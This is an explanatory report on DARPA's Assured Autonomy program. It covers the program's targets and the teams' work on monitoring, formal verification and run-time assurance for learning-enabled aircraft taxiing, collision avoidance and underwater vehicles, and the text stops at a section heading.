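# DARPA's Assured Autonomy program: its later phases, its close and its results against its goals

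## The goals set in 2017 and the position after the first phase

Assured Autonomy was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US military. The program studied how to produce evidence that a vehicle that relies on machine learning is safe, both before it goes into service and while it is running. DARPA announced it in August 2017, with Sandeep Neema as program manager, and planned 48 months of work, from spring 2018 to spring 2022. The companies, universities and laboratories that did the research, called "performers" by DARPA, tried their tools on aircraft, underwater vehicles and a military ground vehicle.

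### Why testing and standards fell short

All of these vehicles are cyber-physical systems, machines in which software senses and controls physical processes. A car with electronic brakes is another example, and *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a slide briefing for prospective bidders, uses braking to explain the problem. With manual brake-by-wire, the driver presses a pedal and software carries the command to the brakes. Engineers can specify what that software must do and check that it does it. With automated braking, a trained neural network identifies obstacles in camera images and an adaptive controller works the brakes. The network is a learning-enabled component, which means its behaviour comes from training and not from a written specification. The briefing marks safety assurance as possible for the manual system and impossible for the automated one.

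One way to test the safety of an automated car is to drive it and count the crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving this would take. If a fleet has no failures, the number of miles n needed to show a per-mile reliability R with confidence C is n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R). Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the cars' death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Showing that the cars are 20 per cent better than human drivers, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Neema put those last two figures on his opening slide.

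Common events require far less driving. Under the same no-failure assumption, 3.9 million miles, or two months, would be enough for reported injuries. The argument is therefore strongest for rare disasters. DARPA (2017) warned in its launch announcement that simulation, too, gives very little confidence about improbable events with grave consequences.

Safety standards have a different gap. Cofer (2020) explains it using DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a slide deck from the avionics company Collins Aerospace. Under DO-178C, engineers must show that the software does what its requirements state and nothing else. They derive tests from the requirements, then measure which code those tests exercised, to find any code with no requirement behind it. This method does not work for a neural network, because nobody can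 trace its code back to a designer's intention. Neema's complaint in the launch announcement was that existing assurance methods presume systems that do not learn once deployed, but Cofer's objection applies even to a network that never changes after training.

### What continual assurance was meant to add

According to DARPA's web page for Assured Autonomy, the program's goal is continual assurance. This means that engineers provide provisional evidence at design time that a system is safe and works correctly, then monitor and update that evidence while the system operates. An experiment at Vanderbilt University, which did research for the program, shows why the design-time evidence can only be provisional.

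Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, built an emergency braking system in a driving simulator. One network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle from camera images, and a second learned component uses that distance and the car's speed to set the brakes. Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues give the settings in *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. The car starts at 90 to 100 km/h, about 100 metres from a stopped vehicle, and should halt one to three metres short of it. The training images had simulated rain between 0 and 20 on a scale that runs to 100. Heavier rain changes only the images, not the tyres' grip, but it can make the distance estimate wrong enough to cause a collision.

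Good test results for that network are therefore conditional evidence, which holds only while stated assumptions hold, in this case that the rain is light. Mathematical proofs have the same limit. HRL Laboratories' *The ExACT Tools for Safe Autonomy* describes proofs that a car will not skid or hit the car in front, given assumptions about road friction and the state of the tyres. If the road ices over, the proofs are still mathematically valid but no longer apply to the car.

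The assumptions must be checked during operation. An assurance monitor is software that checks whether a learning-enabled component is still working under the conditions for which there is evidence. *Workflow Automation for Cyber Physical System Development Processes* (2020), on Vanderbilt's tools, describes monitors that run in parallel with the component and attach a confidence value to each of its outputs.

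Cai and Koutsoukos's monitor compares each camera frame with a calibration set of images not used to train it. A network redraws the frame, and the error in the redrawing measures how strange the frame is. The frame's p-value is the share of calibration images with an error at least as high. If 4 images out of 1,000 score that high, the p-value is 0.004. When frames come from the same distribution as the training images, the chance that a p-value falls below a chosen threshold is no greater than the threshold. This limits the rate of false flags but not the rate of missed dangers. To avoid alarms over single odd values, the monitor redraws each frame several times, combines the p-values into a statistic that grows only when many of them are small, and raises the alarm when the accumulated total passes a limit.

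In simulation, the monitor gave very few false alarms and reacted in under a second. At its starting speed, though, the car travels 25 to 28 metres in a second, a quarter of the available road.

Because an alarm alone does not stop a car, run-time assurance also includes a backup. Monitors watch the unproven component and hand control to a simpler, trusted one when the vehicle nears a safety limit. On one of his slides, Cofer raised the open question of whether anyone can define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network they guard. If not, the verification problem has only moved from the network to the monitors and backup.

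An assurance case brings all this together in a structured argument that links a claim of safety to the evidence for it. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020), also from the Vanderbilt work, uses the example of a small car that must keep a minimum distance from the car ahead. The claim that it does so would rest on narrower claims about the camera network, the controller and the brakes. Each of those needs evidence from tests or from formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a given range. An assurance case is normally a fixed document. The program's goal was a dynamic assurance case, which software re-evaluates during operation as new evidence arrives. Heavy rain, for example, would weaken the claim about the camera network and every claim that rests on it.

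### Four technical areas and a 48-month plan

Neema divided the work into four technical areas. Design for assurance covered tools for use before deployment, chiefly formal verification and simulations that provoke unexpected behaviour. Assurance monitoring and control covered monitors and learning algorithms with built-in safety constraints. Dynamic assurance covered the assurance cases. The last area, integration and experimentation platforms, supplied the test vehicles, their simulators and the challenge problems, which were defined vehicle tasks such as following a taxiway centreline.

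The areas depended on one another. Design teams would produce conditional evidence and tell the monitoring teams which conditions to watch, and the dynamic assurance teams would build the argument from the work of both. Neema's rules barred any organisation that won a platform award from winning work in the other three areas, which would keep the organisations setting the tests separate from those being tested.

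The plan allowed 18 months for research and prototype tools, 15 months for scaling the tools up, and 15 months for maturing and integrating them. Each phase would end with a demonstration, the last a "capstone" in spring 2022. Neema's example was an autonomous ship that had to obey the rules for avoiding collisions at sea. The plan kept the ship in simulation for the first two phases and moved to a physical vehicle only in the third. The performers began working with real vehicles much sooner.

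DARPA also promised that the tools would be public, for both commercial and military use, and the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal (2021) later listed them. The agency uses the term "transition" for adoption by users after DARPA's funding stops.

### The targets

Neema's briefing contained one table of numbers. "LEC" stands for learning-enabled component.

| Measure | State of the art in 2017 | Phase one | Phase two | Phase three |
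|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalability of design-time assurance | 10+ dimensions; not applicable to LECs | 20 dimensions, 1–2 LECs (low) | 40 dimensions, 2–4 LECs (mid) | 100 dimensions, 4–6 LECs (high) |
| Monitoring overhead | Not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Dynamic assurance | Not applicable | 10 pieces of conditional evidence | 100 pieces | 1,000 pieces |
| Physical trials needed for assurance | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1 times | 0.01 times | 0.001 times |

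Under the targets in the last row, if engineers needed 10,000 to 100,000 physical trials in 2017, they should need 1,000 to 10,000 after phase one, 100 to 1,000 after phase two, and 10 to 100 by the end of the program.

Dimensions are the quantities an analysis has to track at once. The braking car has two, its speed and its distance to the obstacle. "Low", "mid" and "high" seem to refer to the complexity of the learned components, though the slides contain no explicit definition.

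Overhead is the share of the system's normal computing resources that the monitors use. It matters because a monitor and the network it watches often run on the same small computer. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) studied this competition for resources in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, which was done outside the program as far as the paper shows. Giving the detector more time can make it more accurate but leaves less time for the braking network. By tuning the two together, they cut their measure of risk by 42.3 per cent with no extra resources. Cai and Koutsoukos reported that their monitor took about as long to run as the networks it watched. Whether that would meet a 10 per cent limit depends on how much of the whole system's computing those networks use, so the figure cannot go straight into the table.

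The targets in the table were not very binding. Neema headed it "illustration purposes" and asked bidders to propose their own quantitative metrics for the same four objectives. His slides have no rule for what counts as one piece of conditional evidence or one physical trial. A performer could meet every milestone in its own proposal without publishing a number that corresponds to any in the table.

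### Who worked on which vehicle

At a panel of the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) in January 2021, Neema showed a map of the program's performers, which ARLIS's *Should You Rely on That AI?* (2021) reproduces. The map sorts the performers by type of work, not by vehicle. DARPA's account of the first phase, *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), matches them to vehicles, and the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal names the members of the Collins team.

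| Platform | Supplier of the vehicle | Performers | Their work on the 2021 map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | Boeing | University of California, Berkeley | Simulation-based testing, test generation, monitoring |
| Air | Boeing | Collins Aerospace, with Stanford, Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota | Formal verification, test generation, monitor generation, recovery, assurance cases |
| Air | Boeing | SGT | Assurance cases |
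| Underwater | Northrop Grumman | Vanderbilt University | Formal verification, simulation, monitor generation, monitoring, assurance cases |
| Underwater | Northrop Grumman | University of Pennsylvania | Formal verification, monitoring, assurance cases |
| Ground | US Army Ground Vehicle Systems Center, with HRL Laboratories | HRL Laboratories, with CMU (Carnegie Mellon University) | Formal verification |

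The map lists three more names without a vehicle: Imperial for formal verification, and Galois and DOLL for monitor generation and recovery. Galois' *Assured Learning* describes the company's project as a verification framework for several domains.

In the map's ground entry, HRL is listed both as a tool builder and, alongside the Army centre, as a platform provider. The 2017 rules were supposed to exclude this double role, and the map does not show why HRL had it. The ground results were therefore tested less independently than the others.

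### The first-phase demonstrations

DARPA published its account in January 2020, shortly after the first phase ended. Neema highlighted three of "several" successes, so they are not a representative sample of everything the teams tried.

The aircraft teams worked on taxiing. Boeing supplied a ground simulator and a small test aircraft; Inside Defense had earlier reported that Boeing's test assets included a modified Cessna. Berkeley contributed VerifAI, a toolkit that searches simulated scenarios for failures. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues used it to find faults in Boeing's centreline-tracking network and retrain the network, as they report in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). On the live aircraft, the assurance software detected an obstacle and steered around it. When the camera was obscured or its image was noisy, the software stopped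 the aircraft until it could continue safely.

Collins built a run-time assurance design on the same Boeing platform. Separate monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline using satellite positioning, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, and the system relied on whichever was most certain. According to Cofer, it could then leave the network in charge, slow the aircraft or halt it. Slowing the aircraft was meant to prevent needless stops on the runway by giving the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. To provoke failures, the team deliberately trained the network badly, for instance by using only morning images and then running it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020), the team's conference paper, describes the work as a demonstration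 of how such techniques "could be used". That description is about right, because the team had planted the defect and knew what to look for.

For ground vehicles, HRL first used its tools to compute situations in which a learned component would misbehave, then confirmed in simulation that those situations led to unsafe behaviour. It then moved to a real vehicle, the Polaris MRZR, which had to follow a planned path and avoid obstacles using a learned component that sorted laser-scanner points into ground and not-ground. HRL had verified that component against mathematical correctness properties. DARPA reported "significant performance improvements over a baseline system", but did not name the baseline or give the size of the improvement.

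The Vanderbilt and Pennsylvania teams worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that inspected seafloor infrastructure without a prior map. They used Vanderbilt's toolchain, ALC, to train and evaluate the vehicle's learned components. *Workflow Automation for Cyber Physical System Development Processes* describes how the team used simulation to vary the layout of a pipeline, the vehicle's starting point and the obstacles in its way, trained the perception network on the results, and then trained a monitor for it. DARPA reported that the vehicle needed much less time and energy for its test mission and could do in one mission what would typically take several, but these performance gains are not by themselves evidence of safety.

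DARPA's account gives no measurements for any row of the 2017 table, including dimensions, overhead, conditional evidence and trials saved, so readers cannot tell from it whether the program met its phase-one targets. Neema said that important work remained before the technologies would be eligible for real-world deployment. He said phase two would mature and scale them, cover more hazard scenarios, help them cope better with changes in the environment, and improve what a vehicle does when something goes wrong. Of those tasks, only scaling had its own row in the table.

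## Aircraft: from taxiing to collision avoidance in flight, 2020 to 2022

Boeing's taxiing system, TaxiNet, has to keep an aircraft on the centreline of a runway using a camera on the right wing. A neural network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance left or right of the centreline and the angle between its heading and the runway. A conventional controller uses those estimates to steer. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes a network with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. Each image has 360 by 200 pixels in three colours, or 216,000 numbers.

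Cofer wrote in his 2020 slides that engineers could not yet rely on formal methods to rule out unintended behaviour in learned components. The Berkeley team looked for TaxiNet's failures in simulation instead.

### Finding TaxiNet's failures with VerifAI

In the TaxiNet study, VerifAI varied six conditions that a pilot would recognise, rather than individual pixels. These were the aircraft's starting position along and across the runway, its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. For each combination, a flight simulator generated the camera images and TaxiNet steered for 30 seconds.

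Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Many tests started up to 8 metres away, so for those runs Fremont and colleagues relaxed the rule to require the aircraft to come within 1.5 metres during the first ten seconds and then stay there. VerifAI gives each run a score, called its robustness, that is positive if the run obeyed the rule and negative if not. Under Boeing's original rule, a run that strayed as far as 1 metre from the centreline would score 0.5, and one that strayed as far as 4 metres would score −2.5. Search algorithms can use the score to move towards conditions that almost cause a failure.

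TaxiNet failed so often that random sampling was enough to find failures. It satisfied the relaxed rule in 55.2 per cent of more than 4,000 runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1 per cent.

The team then plotted the scores against each condition to find out why. TaxiNet did badly in dim early-morning light. It also veered off between 1,350 and 1,500 metres down the runway, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. On clear afternoons it behaved erratically, even though the runway was bright and easy to see. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon, and when they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour disappeared. They also replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading. Every failed case they retried then passed, which showed that the fault was in the network and not in the controller.

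To fix it, they trained new versions on simulated images, using the same number of images as before.

| Version | Training images | Runs that obeyed the rule | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Boeing's original selection | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Generic | Random sample of the simulated conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton | Evenly spread sample of the same conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
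| Specialised | Extra images from the start of the runway and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

The specialised version rarely left the runway at the intersection, but it still tended to stray several metres there, and it did worse than the other retrained versions elsewhere. When the team gave the generic version further training with added images of the intersection, a known weakness, its success rate fell from 82 to 73 per cent.

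Fremont and colleagues called a 14 per cent failure rate clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system. The gains may also be smaller outside the simulator, because the new training images and the test runs came from the same range of simulated conditions. Even 4,000 runs without a failure would have proved little about rare failures. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 1,300. VerifAI was useful here because it found causes of failure that engineers could act on. Assured Autonomy was one of several funders of the work.

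### SGT's measure of confidence

SGT, working under an Assured Autonomy contract, tried to calculate whether the current estimate in a taxiing aircraft's control system is sound, which cannot be determined from a success rate over thousands of runs. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, started with the network alone. Their 2020 paper covers the whole taxiing system and calculates the probability that the aircraft is actually within 2 metres of the centreline.

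Asaadi and colleagues used a dynamic Bayesian network, a probability model that uses its estimates from one moment to calculate those for the next. It divides the width of the runway into nine bands and estimates the probability that the aircraft is in each. It combines the aircraft's previous position, TaxiNet's last estimates (which affect the steering), the current camera image, and a warning flag for images unlike the training data. A set of 280 decision trees converts the image into probabilities. The confidence figure is the total probability of the seven bands within 2 metres of the centreline. The model also predicts about two seconds ahead, a period they based on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre line.

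The system stopped treating taxiing as assured when the model estimated at least a 30 per cent chance that the aircraft was outside the limit. SGT and its industrial partners chose that threshold by engineering judgement, weighing the danger of leaving the runway against the nuisance of frequent stops. The software then turned the estimate into a command to continue, slow down or stop.

The most revealing test used a version of TaxiNet trained in clear weather and run under overcast skies at 12:15 pm. TaxiNet's own estimates identified 1 per cent of the moments when the aircraft was more than 2 metres off. The Bayesian model identified 99 per cent, but it also raised a false alarm at a fifth of the safe moments. In clear weather at 11:45 am, the Bayesian model missed a fifth of the real violations. With a differently trained TaxiNet, it scored perfectly in three morning tests. All these tests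 were in simulation.

The model shares a weakness with the network it checks, because it too was trained on data, in this case about 37,000 simulated images. Asaadi and colleagues designed it to spread its probability evenly when its inputs differ from its training data, so that it would not be confidently wrong. But an even spread over nine bands puts only two ninths of the probability, or 22 per cent, outside the limit. This is below the 30 per cent threshold, so complete uncertainty would not by itself stop the aircraft. The researchers left assurance of the model itself to future work. They described its software as small but gave no overhead figure to compare with the 2017 target.

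### The Collins run-time assurance design

Collins avoided learned models for most of its checks. Its design follows ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for keeping complex software on uncrewed aircraft within safe limits. The three monitors that estimate the distance from the centreline have an order of preference:

- The satellite monitor calculates position from satellite velocity readings and is the preferred source.
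- The image monitor finds the painted line with ordinary edge detection. It takes over when the satellite signal is missing or less accurate, and it also corrects the satellite monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor calculates position from acceleration, starting from the best estimate of the other two. The system uses it only when both are unavailable.

A fourth monitor checks whether TaxiNet's current images resemble its training data. If they do, TaxiNet can take over again after a temporary slowdown or halt.

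In the switching logic, a selector chooses among the estimates, and a contingency manager then sets the aircraft's speed based on its current distance from the centreline and where it would stop if it braked. Stopping is the trusted fallback. According to Cofer, the team generated both parts from formal specifications, with a proof that the software matched them.

The team also modelled the whole architecture and checked it with AGREE, a tool for assume-guarantee contracts, in which a component guarantees something about its output as long as certain assumptions about its input hold. AGREE checks that the separate guarantees add up to the requirement for the whole system. Cofer's slides name the tool but don't list the contracts. A simple set might work as follows. The satellite monitor guarantees that its error stays below a fixed bound, assuming a healthy signal. The contingency manager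 guarantees that it will order a halt before the estimated distance plus that bound reaches the runway's edge, and the brakes guarantee a maximum stopping distance. Together these guarantees would keep the aircraft on the runway even if TaxiNet were inaccurate.

In another test with a badly trained network, the team trained TaxiNet only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Berkeley's discovery about shadows suggests that a fault tied to the time of day is realistic. The network's position estimates were wrong, so the controller steered the aircraft away from the centreline. Light doesn't affect satellite velocity readings, so the satellite monitor could still track the drift. The selector passed the monitor's estimate to the contingency manager, which calculated that the aircraft would stop too far from the centreline. In Cofer's demonstration, the system issued slow and halt commands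 based on that prediction and kept the aircraft safe.

### Avoiding another aircraft

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so it needs a different fallback. Cofer's 2020 slides list collision avoidance as the program's phase-two challenge problem, and decisions about aborting a landing or take-off as further problems.

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes the network that Boeing trained for the task. The paper acknowledges DARPA funding without naming a program. The network had to steer around one other aircraft, the "intruder", at the same altitude and then return to its route. It learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) over about a million simulated encounters, or roughly three years of simulated flight. The training simulator was simpler than a real aircraft and deliberately more restrictive,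 so a path that worked in the simulator should be flyable. For example, it allowed turns of up to 3 degrees a second, while the real aircraft could manage 5.

The network has eight inputs, including the speeds of both aircraft and the distance between them, and two hidden layers of 256 nodes. The system takes less than 60 milliseconds to produce a path of 20 waypoints covering 400 seconds. An autopilot follows the waypoints, which engineers can inspect beforehand.

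In more than 10,000 random simulated encounters, the system avoided the intruder and returned to its route 98 per cent of the time. In most of the failures, the aircraft started so close together that a conflict was probably inevitable. Osipychev and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the network needed a safety layer. The test conditions were also generous, because the system had perfect information about an intruder that never changed course.

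Boeing flew the system in 2021 near Moses Lake, Washington, on a Cessna 208 Caravan, with a second aircraft as the intruder. Cofer and colleagues presented the flight test at an avionics conference in 2022, and *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a later slide deck (Cofer, 2023), shows how the safety layer worked. When an alert came in, Boeing's network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a path. Collins's software predicted where the intruder would go and where each path would take the test aircraft, then checked whether the two aircraft would stay far enough apart. A selector chose one of the proposed paths, and the aircraft's executive software carried it out.

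Cofer's slides show this system handling various encounter angles, a deliberately defective network and a moving storm. They also show it replanning so that its safety check reached further ahead. The network Osipychev and colleagues describe has inputs for only one intruder, so it could not take account of an aircraft and a storm together. The slides do not separate flown cases from simulated ones or give the number of times the monitor intervened. They establish how the system was meant to work and that Boeing and Collins installed it on an aircraft, but they include no measure of its reliability.

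### What Marabou found

Cong Liu, Cofer and Boeing's Denis Osipychev later used Marabou, a verification tool, to examine a Boeing collision-avoidance network. Given a network and a set of conditions on its inputs and outputs, Marabou either finds an input that meets them all or proves that none exists. It can therefore cover a whole range of inputs, while a simulation covers one point. The Collins contract for Assured Autonomy, FA8750-18-C-0099, paid for both this work and the taxiing design.

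The network they chose controlled only direction and had two hidden layers of 64 nodes. That implies about 4,800 parameters, over 400 times fewer than TaxiNet. It is also smaller than the network with the 98 per cent success rate, so that figure does not apply to it.

The analysts first asked whether the network could cause the aircraft to break the minimum separation of 2,000 metres. Marabou cannot follow a whole flight, so they looked at the moment when the aircraft were exactly that far apart. The distance d then changes at the rate

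ḋ = v_i cos(β − ψ) − v_o cos(β − ωΔt)

where v_i and v_o are the speeds of the intruder and the controlled aircraft, β is the angle to the intruder, ψ is the intruder's heading relative to the controlled aircraft's, and ωΔt is the turn the network orders in one time step. If the speeds are equal and the intruder is on the right, the distance shrinks exactly when ωΔt is greater than ψ. In other words, the controlled aircraft has turned right by more than the difference in their headings.

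The network could turn the aircraft by at most 3 degrees in each one-second step, so if the headings differed by 3 degrees or more, its choice could not affect whether the gap was closing at that moment. The analysts therefore considered only smaller differences, where the network could prevent a violation. They found violations at every intruder angle they tried, from 0 to 180 degrees. They attributed this to training, which had rarely put the aircraft in these positions.

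They then checked six typical encounters, and the network behaved as expected in only one. For that case, Cofer reports a proof that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. The proof applies to an aircraft on its planned course with the intruder alongside, so it does not contradict the violations found at other positions. In another case, the aircraft failed to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

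The network could also be unstable. At one of five test points, changing the inputs by no more than 0.02 on their normalised scale (3.6 degrees for an angle) switched its output from a hard left turn to a right turn. Sensor noise of that size could make an aircraft weave from side to side.

The analysis covers single moments, and two aircraft slightly less than 2,000 metres apart still have time to act, so these faults do not show that the aircraft would have collided. But the analysts say the network had already flown in the two-aircraft test, so a successful flight had not been enough to rule the faults out.

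The air team's figures are hard to compare with Neema's phase-two targets of 40 dimensions and two to four learned components. VerifAI searched six dimensions, Marabou handled eight inputs, and each study involved only one learned component. If these are the right measures, the work fell well short of the targets. The team ran its thousands of trials in simulation, whereas Neema's target was for fewer physical trials.

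### Safe limits without a correct network

Run-time assurance limits the harm a faulty network can do but does not show that the network is correct, and Marabou's results strengthen this objection. Cofer accepts it. He writes in his 2020 slides that the network may still contain surprises and that the architecture is meant to stop them from affecting safety. This is a reasonable answer if the monitors and backup are sound, since engineers can specify them precisely and prove that they meet their specifications.

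The limits are reliable only if their assumptions hold, though. The phase-two goal was to keep aircraft apart "given assumptions about traffic behavior". If an intruder turns unexpectedly, the network's path and the safety check could both be wrong for the same reason. In the taxiing design, satellite positioning that is accurate enough to catch TaxiNet's mistakes may also be accurate enough to steer the aircraft, in which case TaxiNet adds little. TaxiNet would be most useful when there is no satellite signal and the painted line is hidden, but the remaining inertial check gets worse with time. Run-time assurance is therefore more convincing for collision avoidance, where a conventional planner can keep aircraft apart safely and the network might do so more efficiently.

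Regulators have not settled how to certify such networks. In April 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was still finalising its certification standards for systems that detect and avoid other aircraft, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* (2026). The flights in that report tested ACAS X, an FAA algorithm. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* explains that ACAS X makes its decisions from large tables of numbers, and that neural networks are an experimental way to compress them. Approving ACAS X would therefore not settle how to certify the networks.

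In 2023 Cofer expected progress to come first with small networks that take a few well-defined numbers as inputs. He thought these could eventually qualify for even the most critical functions, while networks that interpret images could not yet do so. TaxiNet, which interprets images, would therefore not yet qualify, while Boeing's collision-avoidance network is a plausible candidate. But Cofer's conditions also include a justification that the network has no unintended behaviour, and analysis with Marabou found such behaviour in the version it covered.

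## Underwater and ground vehicles, 2020 to 2022

In the later underwater work, the vehicle still had to follow a pipeline along the seafloor. It had to stay within sonar range of the pipe, steer around obstacles, and cope with faults such as a jammed fin or a weak thruster. Northrop Grumman ran the platform and helped the University of Pennsylvania develop its simulator.

A slide in *Supply Chain Dilemmas* (Scherlis, 2021), a deck by the director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, shows Northrop Grumman's Iver3, an uncrewed underwater vehicle, and a neural network for processing sonar, but gives no results for either. Vanderbilt and Pennsylvania tested their tools on different vehicles, and all their figures come from simulation rather than trials in water. Pennsylvania's vehicle steered with fins, while Vanderbilt's studies of risk and faults used the BlueROV2, which has six thrusters.

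### The ALC toolchain

Vanderbilt's project ran from April 2018 to April 2022 with $7.4 million in funding, according to Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)*. Its ALC toolchain is a set of design tools that engineers use through a web browser. For the pipeline vehicle, the work runs in this order:

1. Engineers model the vehicle as connected blocks of hardware and software. The version in *Workflow Automation for Cyber Physical System Development Processes* has two learned components. A perception network labels every pixel of a sonar image as pipeline, seafloor or obstacle, and a control network uses those labels to steer.
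2. The toolchain runs the simulator repeatedly with different missions and surroundings, and stores the data.
3. It trains the perception network on labelled images and the control network by trial and error over random missions.
4. It builds an assurance monitor for each network.
5. Engineers test the networks in further simulations, measuring things like distance from the ideal path, and apply formal verification.
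6. They attach the results to an assurance case and install the networks and monitors in the vehicle's software.

If a network falls short, a script can change the settings and repeat earlier steps. The toolchain records the data, settings and earlier networks behind each result, so another engineer can reproduce it. This makes the evidence easier to check but not stronger. The toolchain could presumably have counted the pieces of conditional evidence in Neema's table, but Vanderbilt's descriptions of the toolchain give no count.

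### Proving that the vehicle misses an obstacle

For step five, Vanderbilt used reachability analysis. The software starts from a range of possible states, calculates every state the vehicle could be in one time step later, and repeats. If none of those states is in a forbidden zone, the modelled vehicle cannot enter it.

Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, applied this to a network that steers around obstacles. The network has two hidden layers of 32 nodes and takes two inputs, the distance to the obstacle and how close the vehicle would pass on its present course. The full simulator was too complicated to analyse, so the team replaced the sonar and one conversion step with two more neural networks, and the vehicle's motion with a linear model with eight state variables. In a validation run, the linear model's path was on average about 0.6 metres from the simulator's.

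The vehicle had to stay more than 2 metres from the centre of a one-metre box. The analysis showed that it would in three of four scenarios, over periods of up to 30 seconds. In the fourth, the vehicle started within 17 metres of the box, heading towards it, and the calculated set of possible states touched the forbidden zone after 11 seconds. This result is inconclusive because the method overestimates that set at each step and may include states the vehicle could never reach.

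Each of these proofs covers little more than one starting point, because the starting range was only 0.0001 either side of each state value. The modelling error is also nearly a third of the 2-metre margin. The three networks would fall within Neema's phase-two range of two to four learned components, but two of them only stand in for conventional parts. The eight state variables are also far short of 40 dimensions.

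The team could verify a much larger network when the range of inputs was small enough. Karsai reports in *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI* that a robustness proof for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, took about ten minutes on one processor core. The proof covered an image with a noise pattern designed to fool the network, added at no more than 2 × 10⁻⁸ of the pattern's full strength. The number of parameters in a network is therefore a poor measure of how much a proof covers.

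Pennsylvania's tool, Verisig, also analyses the network and vehicle together over time, whereas the Marabou analysis of Boeing's network covered single moments. Penn Engineering's *Integrated Static and Dynamic Approaches to High-Assurance for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes how Verisig turns the network into an equivalent hybrid system, a model that combines continuous change with discrete switches. The conversion works for the common S-shaped node function σ because σ, like a moving object's position, can be described by a simple differential equation, dσ/dx = σ(1 − σ). Verisig joins the result to a model of the vehicle, and an existing tool, Flow*, checks whether the combination can break its specification. Penn's description gives no network sizes or running times.

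### What conformal monitors guarantee

Vanderbilt based its monitors on conformal prediction, the method that the braking car's monitor uses to compare new images with held-out calibration images.

Suppose that 3 of 99 calibration examples are at least as unusual as the new input. The p-value is then (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04, where the added ones count the new input itself. If all 100 examples come from the same source, the new one is equally likely to have any rank among them, so the chance that it is one of the four most unusual is 4 per cent. Karsai leaves out the added ones, which gives 3/99, or about 0.03. The difference shrinks as the calibration set grows.

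This guarantee assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution. Successive images from a moving vehicle are not independent, because each looks much like the last. That is one reason why Cai and Koutsoukos's monitor redraws each frame several times: the redrawn versions act as independent samples for that moment. The monitor then combines their p-values with a formula called a martingale:

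M = ∏ ε pᵢ^(ε − 1)

It can average M over all values of ε between 0 and 1. With ε fixed at 0.5, for example, a p-value of 0.04 multiplies the total by 2.5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Five values of 0.04 in a row would raise the total from 1 to about 98. If conditions have not shifted, the multiplier averages 1, so the total does not tend to grow.

The 4 per cent limit no longer applies once conditions shift. Karsai lists several possible causes of an alarm, including a rare example from familiar conditions, a truly new situation, and training data that were not independent. The monitor can also miss a shift. For instance, a stretch of bare seafloor might be easy to redraw and so look normal to the monitor even though the pipe has disappeared.

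Another type of monitor checks the network's answer as well as its input. *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2020) tested one on traffic signs and robot navigation. Such a monitor generally calculates a p-value for each possible label and discards labels whose p-value is below a threshold. With a threshold of 5 per cent, it would discard the correct label at most 5 per cent of the time. If several labels remain, it cannot give a definite answer. The 5 per cent is an average over inputs like those in the calibration set, so the error rate could be much higher in murky water and lower in clear water.

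They compared compact summaries of the inputs to make this fast enough for real-time use. Boursinos and Koutsoukos trained a network to produce those summaries and tested it on a wall-following robot, speaker recognition and traffic signs (*Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction*, 2021). Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues applied the approach to a simulated BlueROV2 underwater vehicle, where a conformal monitor checked a network that diagnosed faults (*Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, 2021).

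### ReSonAte's running estimate of risk

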